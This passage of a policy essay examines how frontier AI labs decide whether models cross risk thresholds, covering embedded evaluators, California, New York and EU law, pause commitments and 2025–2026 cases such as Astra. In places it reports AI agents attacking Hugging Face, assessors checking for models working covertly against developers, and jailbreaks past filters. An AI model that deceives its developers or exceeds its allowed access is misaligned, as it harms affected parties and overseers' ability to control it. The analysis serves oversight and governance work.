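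Funding raises a similar problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consultancy Accenture would also evaluate Anthropic's models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the firm that will judge it, and that Anthropic concedes pooled or government funding would be better.

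### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's promise in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations. The table sets out their terms, drawn from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

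| Assessor | Subject | What it can see | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Selected models, training data, test results and flagged behaviour, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from during training, records of its behaviour, and monitoring data | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
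| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Same as METR, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of the four can declare that a threshold has been crossed. They mostly examine how models behave and whether the company would notice misbehaviour, rather than the capabilities that OpenAI's thresholds cover. An assessor could do excellent work under these terms without examining whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a weapon.

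Apollo can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, and that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

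OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

Unusually, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and its complete findings, including any not made public, go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Because the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions, this gives an outside judgment a short route to people who can act on it.

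Google has no arrangement comparable to those its two rivals have announced, but it took part in a METR pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Except where the report noted otherwise, METR found that no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The pilot assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies and did not decide whether any company had crossed a threshold.

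### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

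The law defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, but it doesn't specify which model abilities create such a risk or name a public body to decide whether a model has them. This gives companies some incentive to write loose frameworks, because they are less likely to breach a framework that commits them to little.

New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have applied that standard regardless of what the developer's own framework contained. That December, the governor and legislators agreed to replace the standard with an approach close to California's, adding a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act is due to take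 effect in January 2027.

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary route to complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and send their assessments to the EU's AI Office. The companies still choose the tiers themselves. OpenAI describes its decision under the code as a "holistic judgment" and gives the board of its Irish subsidiary responsibility for oversight in Europe.

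The European Commission can disagree with a lab's own assessment under the code. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would be ruling on systemic risk under the Act, not on whether a model had met the wording of a lab's threshold, but the practical effect could be the same.

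Whether a lab has followed its framework can depend on who interprets it, as an early dispute in California showed. *Fortune* reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the state's new law by releasing a coding model with High cyber capability without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. Under the law, only the attorney general can bring such a case, so a watchdog cannot get a court to rule on the wording.

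California's first major action against OpenAI is a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. The suit, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. A court can examine the attack without deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold beforehand. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The commission can act against deceptive claims, so a lab's public statements about its safeguards may matter as much to the commission as its framework does.

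### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Most of these checks depend on employees who are willing to disagree. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

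The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and responded that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the researchers wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A lab has good reasons to protect some information, even from evaluators. But whichever account is right, the episode gives other employees a reason for caution, because someone can evidently lose their job over the line between helping an evaluator and breaching a policy. The effect is hard to measure, since a researcher who decides to keep quiet leaves no record.

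California's law bars retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. It does not protect reports to private evaluators such as METR, although they may be best able to understand a technical concern about a test.

### Judges in other fields

The sponsor of a drug trial, like an AI lab, has paid for the product and hopes for a particular result. Many large trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and a statistician with no financial stake in the drug. In a blinded trial, the committee knows during the study how patients on the drug are doing compared with those on placebo, but the sponsor doesn't. The committee's charter, written before the results come in, often includes stopping boundaries, which are the levels of benefit or harm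 at which the committee should consider recommending an end to the trial.

The Women's Health Initiative tested hormone therapy in a trial of more than 16,000 American women. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up, the monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial because the number of breast cancers had crossed the boundary for harm and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. The National Institutes of Health, which sponsored the trial, ended it.

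The committee only recommended this, and the sponsor made the decision. The committee's influence comes largely from seeing the comparison before the sponsor does, which makes it hard for the sponsor to adjust the analysis or argue that the boundary doesn't apply. An AI lab, by contrast, knows the results before its outside evaluators do and decides which of them the evaluators may see or publish. A drug sponsor also answers to regulators, who can halt a trial even if the sponsor objects.

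Famine analysis brings in independent experts when the stakes rise. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC, is a five-phase international scale of hunger. An area is normally in famine, the highest phase, when at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in 10,000 die each day from hunger or its interaction with disease. National working groups, often led by the government, do the routine analysis. If their evidence points to famine, or they can't agree whether it does, a small group of independent experts called the Famine Review Committee examines the case.

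A government may have political reasons to avoid the word "famine". Sudan suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024 and rejected its methods, but the committee published its findings of famine anyway. Those findings did not oblige anyone to send food or let it through. Governments and armed groups can also close areas to researchers, so a party that cannot veto a finding may still be able to keep the committee from getting the data it needs.

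The famine system differs most clearly from Anthropic's rule in when a case goes to independent judges. Disagreement among the analysts is enough to bring in the Famine Review Committee. A lab could do the same by promising an outside review whenever its own experts disagreed about whether a threshold had been crossed, or whenever it wrote that it could not rule that out.

Intelligence agencies have sometimes kept a separate warning staff because analysts who follow a country every day can become attached to their view of it. From 1979 to 2011 the United States had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning, who could warn senior officials without first persuading the regional specialists. Charles Allen held the post in July 1990, as Iraqi troops gathered near Kuwait. On 25 July he put the chance of an Iraqi attack at more than 60 percent, while many officials and Arab leaders thought Saddam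 Hussein was bluffing. Allen warned again on 1 August, and Iraq invaded the next day.

The separate post got an unpopular judgment to the people in charge, but they were free to disbelieve it. Such a staff may also know less about a country than the specialists do, and officials may discount its alarms because raising them is its job. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group similarly has a right to be heard but no power to decide. It is less independent of the company than an outside committee would be, because the chief executive who receives its warnings also decides whether its members serve another year.

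## What labs promise to do after a crossing

Labs promise a range of responses once they accept that a model has crossed a threshold, from a few more weeks of testing to a halt in training. Anthropic's promises to halt now depend on what its rivals are doing.

### From another test to a halt in training

The least demanding response is more testing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company's Safety Advisory Group can recommend anything from approving a release to further evaluation or stronger protections. Anthropic once had a threshold that led mainly to more testing. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without help into a "checkpoint" in 2024. Reaching it would prompt further evaluation and faster work on safeguards, so it was a trigger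 in the planners' sense.

Stronger safeguards are a greater burden on a lab and its customers. Anthropic's current safeguards against the use of its models for weapons include filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters, and protection of the model's weights. The filters also block some harmless requests, which annoys customers. Monitoring takes computing power, and in August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much as running the models being watched.

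A lab can also restrict access, for instance by lifting the filters only for vetted users, so that it loses only some of its sales. Restrictions can apply inside the company too, as when OpenAI required its strictest isolation for any work involving Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

A lab that withholds a model loses all the sales from it. Some dangers also remain, because staff can still use the unreleased model for research, where sabotage and runaway automation are the main worries. Only halting training limits the growth of the ability itself. A halt is the most expensive response because it also delays every later model.

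The table shows which responses the three labs attach to their main thresholds. The Google DeepMind row describes its February 2025 framework.

| Threshold | Promised response | What a crossing stops by itself | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones | Nothing | None, as they already run |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Nothing | None |
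| Anthropic, sabotage | Describe the model's abilities, the monitoring and the risk | Nothing | Next Risk Report, every 3 to 6 months |
| Anthropic, automated research | Security research, full records of critical development work, alignment checks, reports with outside review | Nothing, unless a promise about rivals applies | Goals in a roadmap that Anthropic can change |
| OpenAI, High | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Release | Before release |
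| OpenAI, Critical | The same, during development as well | Release, and development without those safeguards | Before development continues |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | A safety case that an internal body accepts | General release | Before general release |

By default, OpenAI's policy is to hold back a model that crosses a threshold until it has adequate safeguards, though the chief executive decides when they are good enough. This rule needs no deadline, because the lab loses sales for as long as the model is held back. The rule is less useful if a model turns out to be more dangerous after release, perhaps because someone has built better tools around it. OpenAI promises to reassess its safeguards when new evidence emerges, but sets no time limit for doing so.

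Crossing one of Anthropic's thresholds no longer determines in advance what the company will do. Its Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant decisions about development and release.

OpenAI has the clearest default action of any of the labs, though on a much smaller scale. When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof of danger. But the rule covers a model's behaviour, not its capabilities.

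OpenAI may extend the same logic to whole training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would put this into practice.

### How Anthropic replaced its promise to pause

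Until February 2026, Anthropic had the best-known default action in the field. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces how an exception to the promise grew. Under the first policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to argue for regulation to the US government. This clause was in a footnote,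 and many readers seem to have missed it or given it little weight.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, divides the old commitment between two columns of its main table. One column lists the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do, and another lists recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

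The gap between the columns is widest for the most dangerous models. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at about Level 4 on RAND's scale, a level meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy presented this level of security as the company's own future obligation.

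The rules on automated research changed in a similar way. Under the previous policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped this early threshold, kept only a later and more demanding one, and moved the argument for safety into the recommendations.

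Anthropic wrote two new documents to make up for some of this. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One early goal was to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by people or models. Another was to attack Anthropic's own safeguards internally and find more weaknesses than hundreds of outside bounty hunters would. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments". It will grade its progress publicly, and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it has failed to reach it.

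The Risk Reports explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and defends going ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must then set out the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

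Anthropic used to set its response to a crossing in advance, and now someone has to decide on it at the time. The company can still pause, as an April revision made explicit. In the current text, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where none of its promises requires it, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it had kept a promise to consider pausing. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications.

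### Why Anthropic says it cannot pause alone

Anthropic bases the change on a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. It argues that the danger to society comes from all frontier models together. If one developer pauses to build safeguards and the others carry on without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

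In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons why the old policy had become unworkable. Test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else that a threshold had been crossed. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. RAND had concluded that its top security level, Level 5, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

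Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the higher standards to be easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favour, because outsiders might not have noticed for years that the standards were weak.

The small gaps between labs make the argument more plausible. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as estimating that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and building protection against hostile states could take years.

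But the argument needs a further premise, that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends this premise by appealing to a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread because recruits and customers come to expect them. Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can have some of this influence without being in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, builds on both admissions, arguing that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, it encourages its rivals to run both races. If Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the benefit of spreading them doesn't justify the added racing.

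It is easier to accept a weaker version of Anthropic's claim, that a long pause by one lab would probably not stop the technology and that the lab would lose some influence. It is much harder to say whether that influence is worth more than the time gained, and Anthropic is judging the value of its own presence.

### Rivals as signposts

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now have rules that depend on what their competitors do, which makes the competitors' conduct a signpost.

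OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic's promises are in Appendix A of its policy. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, which are those past its threshold for automated research.

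If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at or near this level can make such an argument, it promises to delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. More broadly, when a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying anything.

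OpenAI's requirements stay in place if it cannot tell what a rival is doing, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay do not apply if Anthropic cannot tell. Williams and Freund describe the same contrast between Anthropic's earlier policy and its current one. The policy used to start from strong safeguards and allow exceptions, but now starts from weaker safeguards and adds more when certain conditions are met.

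The word "all" makes Anthropic's second condition hard to meet. Suppose five competitors are near the frontier and all are careful. If Anthropic has an 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, independently of the others, it has a 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, chance of getting it about all five. The promise would fail to take effect about two times out of three, even though all five competitors were careful.

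Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead holds only until it no longer believes that lead is significant. Delaying shortens the lead, so keeping the promise tends to bring it to an end. If Anthropic were five months ahead and counted anything above three months as significant, it could pause for about two months before the promise lapsed. That may be enough time to finish a set of filters, but not to build defences against a state.

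OpenAI's condition is easier to check because a release is public. OpenAI could read the rival's system card, buy access and have skilled testers try to get past the filters. If the rival had published the weights, testers could also measure what the model does without filters. Deciding whether the rival's safeguards are "comparable" would still take judgment, but outsiders could repeat most of these checks.

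To determine whether its conditions hold, Anthropic has to know about models that nobody has released, and it concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information. Public documents would help only if rivals described their internal models in them. An evaluator with access to several labs would be a better source, since it could confirm that a condition held without passing on anyone's secrets. In METR's pilot in early 2026, four American companies let one evaluator examine their best internal models. No Chinese developer took part, though one that came close to the frontier would probably count as a competitor.

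In both cases, the company that judges whether the signpost has been reached also stands to gain from the answer. OpenAI can relax its requirements if it judges a rival careless, and Anthropic can avoid a delay by not finding out that its rivals are careful. OpenAI must announce any adjustment, which offers some protection because the rival would have a strong incentive to dispute it. Anthropic has no duty to announce that it looked for evidence and found too little.

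### A promise that gets harder to keep

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. A sincere promise to pause can still have this flaw.

In an example with invented numbers, a lab with no serious rivals promises to pause if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. The promise immediately brings the lab 5 units of benefit from recruits, trusting customers and patient regulators. When a model later crosses the threshold too early, the lab would lose 4 units by pausing and 2 units of reputation by breaking the promise.

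| What the lab does | Before the crossing | After the crossing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no promise and continues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promises and pauses | +5 | −4 | +1 |
| Promises and continues anyway | +5 | −2 | +3 |

At the start, the lab does better by promising to pause and then pausing than by making no promise. By the time of the crossing, it already has its 5 units. It would then lose 4 units by pausing but only 2 by carrying on, so it carries on. Anyone who can work this out beforehand will doubt the promise, and then the lab may not get the 5 units.

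The lab would therefore benefit from being able to bind itself. A legal penalty or an outside body with the power to halt training would work if it made the lab lose more than 4 by breaking the promise. Anthropic never had anything this strong. Its board can change the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the main penalty was embarrassment.

All of this assumes that pausing is good for everyone except the lab. Anthropic disputes that assumption in its collective-action argument. A second table illustrates the argument with an invented probability of catastrophe when a careful lab and a less careful rival are both close to building a dangerous model.

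| | Rival pauses too | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Careful lab pauses | 1% | 6% |
| Careful lab continues | 4% | 5% |

If one lab pauses while its rival continues, the risk rises from 5 to 6 percent because the less careful lab takes the lead. A lab that had promised to pause would have to increase the risk to keep its promise. In this case the promise was a mistake from the start, and stronger penalties for breaking it would make the harmful pause more likely.

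The conclusion changes if the pause might persuade the rival, or a government that can restrain the rival. Let p be the chance that it does. The risk after a pause is then:

p × 1% + (1 − p) × 6% = 6% − 5p%

This is below 5 percent whenever p is above 20 percent. If a lone pause carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, p would have to be above 56 percent. If losing the careful lab's lead added almost no risk, so that a lone pause carried a risk of 5.2 percent, a p of 5 percent would be enough.

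People who disagree about the pause commitment mostly disagree about these two numbers. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have spurred others to act, which implies a fairly high p. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expects some companies close behind the frontier to treat a lone pause as an opportunity. He also thinks that a lab that stopped to raise the alarm would look deluded in the current political climate, and that the leader of a race is in the best position to propose a draw. On that view, p is low today, and a pause now would reduce it later.

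A promise to pause only if the rival does too would avoid the worst cell of the table, in which a lab pauses alone. But if each lab waits for evidence that the other has stopped, neither stops. A law that bound both would remove the right-hand column, in which the rival continues. Amodei has proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among labs combined with government measures that change their incentives.

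### The dispute over the old promise

Some of the angriest reactions in February came from people who had relied on the old text. They said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. They argued that a commitment the company could rewrite as soon as it became inconvenient had never been a commitment, and that a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea.

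The company's defenders reply that a policy for a new kind of risk was always going to change a great deal. Karnofsky maintains that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies, which were meant to push companies to build safeguards and to give lawmakers something to copy. He has also said the original policy should not have given such a strong impression that the company was promising to pause unilaterally. Williams and Freund agree with the critics on a narrower point, that Anthropic let people think the commitment was firmer than it was and did not correct them.

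The best argument for the change is that it lets Anthropic's staff describe the risks as they see them. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to adopt safeguards it could not build, or to pause when it thought pausing would be harmful. Staff therefore had a strong reason to conclude that each model was just below the threshold. The change removed that consequence.

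This account of the incentive is persuasive, but removing the consequence is only one remedy. Anthropic could have kept the consequence and let an independent committee, like those that monitor drug trials, decide whether a threshold had been crossed. A pause could still have helped a less careful rival, so the case for version 3.0 rests more on the collective-action argument than on honesty.

Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop the filters against biological and chemical weapons that it put into use in May 2025. Karnofsky concludes that a commitment works best when its target is ambitious but achievable, a standard that the filters met and security against the most capable states did not. The new Roadmap is an attempt to set more goals like the filters. But the old policy made release depend on the filters, whereas Anthropic does not have to stop anything if it misses a Roadmap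 goal. It is not yet clear whether the threat of bad publicity alone will be enough to make it meet those goals.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but came to see it more favourably. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. They also value the Risk Reports for covering models that Anthropic uses only internally.

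They still found the new policy weaker than necessary. Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability, without falling far behind its rivals. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. And if the problem really is one of collective action, they argued, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals in November partly address that last criticism.

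The policy is harder to defend on its more modest promises. Anthropic says it will maintain its present protections whatever its rivals do, but Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to. The collective-action argument does not explain this omission, because Anthropic already has these safeguards, can afford them, and would lose little by promising to close access wherever they stopped working. Such a rule would probably have been useful when 133 million contractor chats went unfiltered.

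Amodei has since described a different condition for stopping. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This if-then statement has no threshold, test or outside judge, because the "if" is a belief held by the company's leaders. In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks. A lab can therefore show restraint without having promised it, but people outside the company can't plan on that restraint.

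### Acting before the crossing

The argument about pausing concerns the moment when a threshold has been crossed but the safeguards aren't ready. Scenario planners try to make that moment less painful. Dewar's hedging actions prepare for a failed assumption, and his shaping actions make the failure less likely. Both can start before any signpost appears, and many are cheap, like the short lease on a shop or the stronger foundations under London's flood defences.

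Hedging can also make a promise easier to keep. Suppose the lab in the first payoff table spends 1 unit on safeguards well before the crossing, and this shortens the eventual pause so that the lab loses 1 unit by pausing instead of 4. It would lose 2 units by breaking its promise, so it now pauses without any outside force. Its total is 5 − 1 − 1, or +3, the same as it would have gained by breaking the promise in the original example.

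Building safeguards late can be expensive and disruptive, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had to create more secure environments for its research and move each piece of work into them. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays", and in mid-August a significant number of training and testing jobs for Astra were still waiting. If the secure environments had already existed, much of this work could have continued. But building them earlier would still have cost money, as does monitoring that uses a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a lab's hedges can cost far more than a scenario planner's hedge of signing a short lease.

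Some shaping actions take almost no effort. Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to seem like a good fit. Anthropic's plan for novel weapons includes another shaping action, which is to work out the most worrying routes to an attack and advise policymakers on how to detect them early. This advice could reduce the danger from every lab's models, including those of rivals that have promised nothing.

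Early action helps least where nobody yet knows how to build the safeguard. Anthropic's Roadmap includes "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and starting it early improves the odds of success. But RAND considers such a defence impossible at present, so a lab can't look up how long it takes to build, as a flood planner can for a wall. Without knowing the lead time, the lab can't work out how far ahead of the threshold to put the trigger.

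## What happened when labs reached thresholds in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI reached several of their own thresholds between May 2025 and November 2026. In most cases they added stronger safeguards without any visible delay, either because the safeguards were nearly ready or because the rule did not require a halt. The exception was Astra, parts of which OpenAI held back in August 2026. The labs also slowed down three times for reasons other than a capability threshold.

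### Anthropic's weapons safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required the company to show that each new model was far enough below its thresholds. One threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below that threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and apply stricter protections called ASL-3. Some of these protections were meant to stop misuse, and others to stop theft of the model's weights.

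Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic could not show to be below the threshold for ASL-3 protections. The company released it with those protections on 22 May 2025, but said it had not established that the model was past the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for the decision. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the older protections.

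Anthropic announced no delay, probably because it had prepared early. Seven months before the release, it had published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards. It intended to vet users who needed fewer restrictions, filter requests and answers in real time, run slower, more thorough checks afterwards, and respond quickly when someone got past the filters. To protect the model's weights, it would require more than one person to authorise access and plant fake weights to catch intruders. Many of the security measures already existed by then. If Anthropic had waited for Opus 4's test results before starting on the rest, it might have had to delay the release for months.

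But Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard just before it first applied. The standard had never covered highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

Anthropic explained the change in its changelog by saying that the main danger from such a model was large numbers of people using it without filters. It said this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards) than through theft, and that few employees would be able to steal the weights anyway. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected at the time that Anthropic had loosened the requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

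Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but an insider who published stolen weights would also give large numbers of people a model without filters. The timing also makes the change harder to trust. Anthropic changed the standard before it had to meet it, so nobody outside the company knows whether it would have met the earlier one.

Another revision, on 31 March, had dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that promise, it would have needed tests for ASL-4 by the time it built Opus 4. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

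The response turned out to be incomplete, because 133 million contractor chats went unfiltered, starting in the month of the release. Anthropic had reached its finding promptly and had most of the safeguards ready, but took almost a year to close the filtering gap.

### OpenAI's first High rating in biology, July 2025

OpenAI's framework required safeguards before the release of any model at the High threshold. In biology, a model met that threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company set out its preparations in June 2025, as its models approached that level, including stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and more security.

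The rating came a month later with ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI launched it on 17 July and treated it as High in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The company made this decision itself and added safeguards against biological misuse. The June preparations were a good use of a trigger because OpenAI began work before any of its models had reached the threshold.

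OpenAI had changed this rule too, though not as close to the event. In the first framework, a model also reached High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. The second edition, published in April 2025, removed this criterion from High and kept only its most dangerous version, under Critical. The change probably made no difference to ChatGPT agent, since OpenAI was concerned about novices. It would matter more for a model that helped experts a lot but novices very little.

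In August 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached the company's early-warning level for help with such weapons, which is one step short of crossing the threshold. Three labs had now warned of similar abilities within about ten weeks, and all three released their models. Caution was relatively easy for them, because filters for weapons questions affect few customers.

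### Astra and the Critical level, August 2026

Caution about cyberattacks has greater drawbacks, because the same skills are useful to attackers, defenders and ordinary programmers. OpenAI's rule is also stricter here. A model at the Critical level needs adequate safeguards during development, so crossing that threshold can interrupt the company's own research.

OpenAI's tests of Astra showed a large advance over a few days. On the evening of 6 August, the company made its first finding, that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

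OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. Of the paused work, OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

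Axios called the delay of OpenAI's Astra model possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). It is hard to say how much of the slowdown the threshold caused, because OpenAI was already dealing with the attack its agents had carried out on Hugging Face in July. The table lists the steps separately.

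| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
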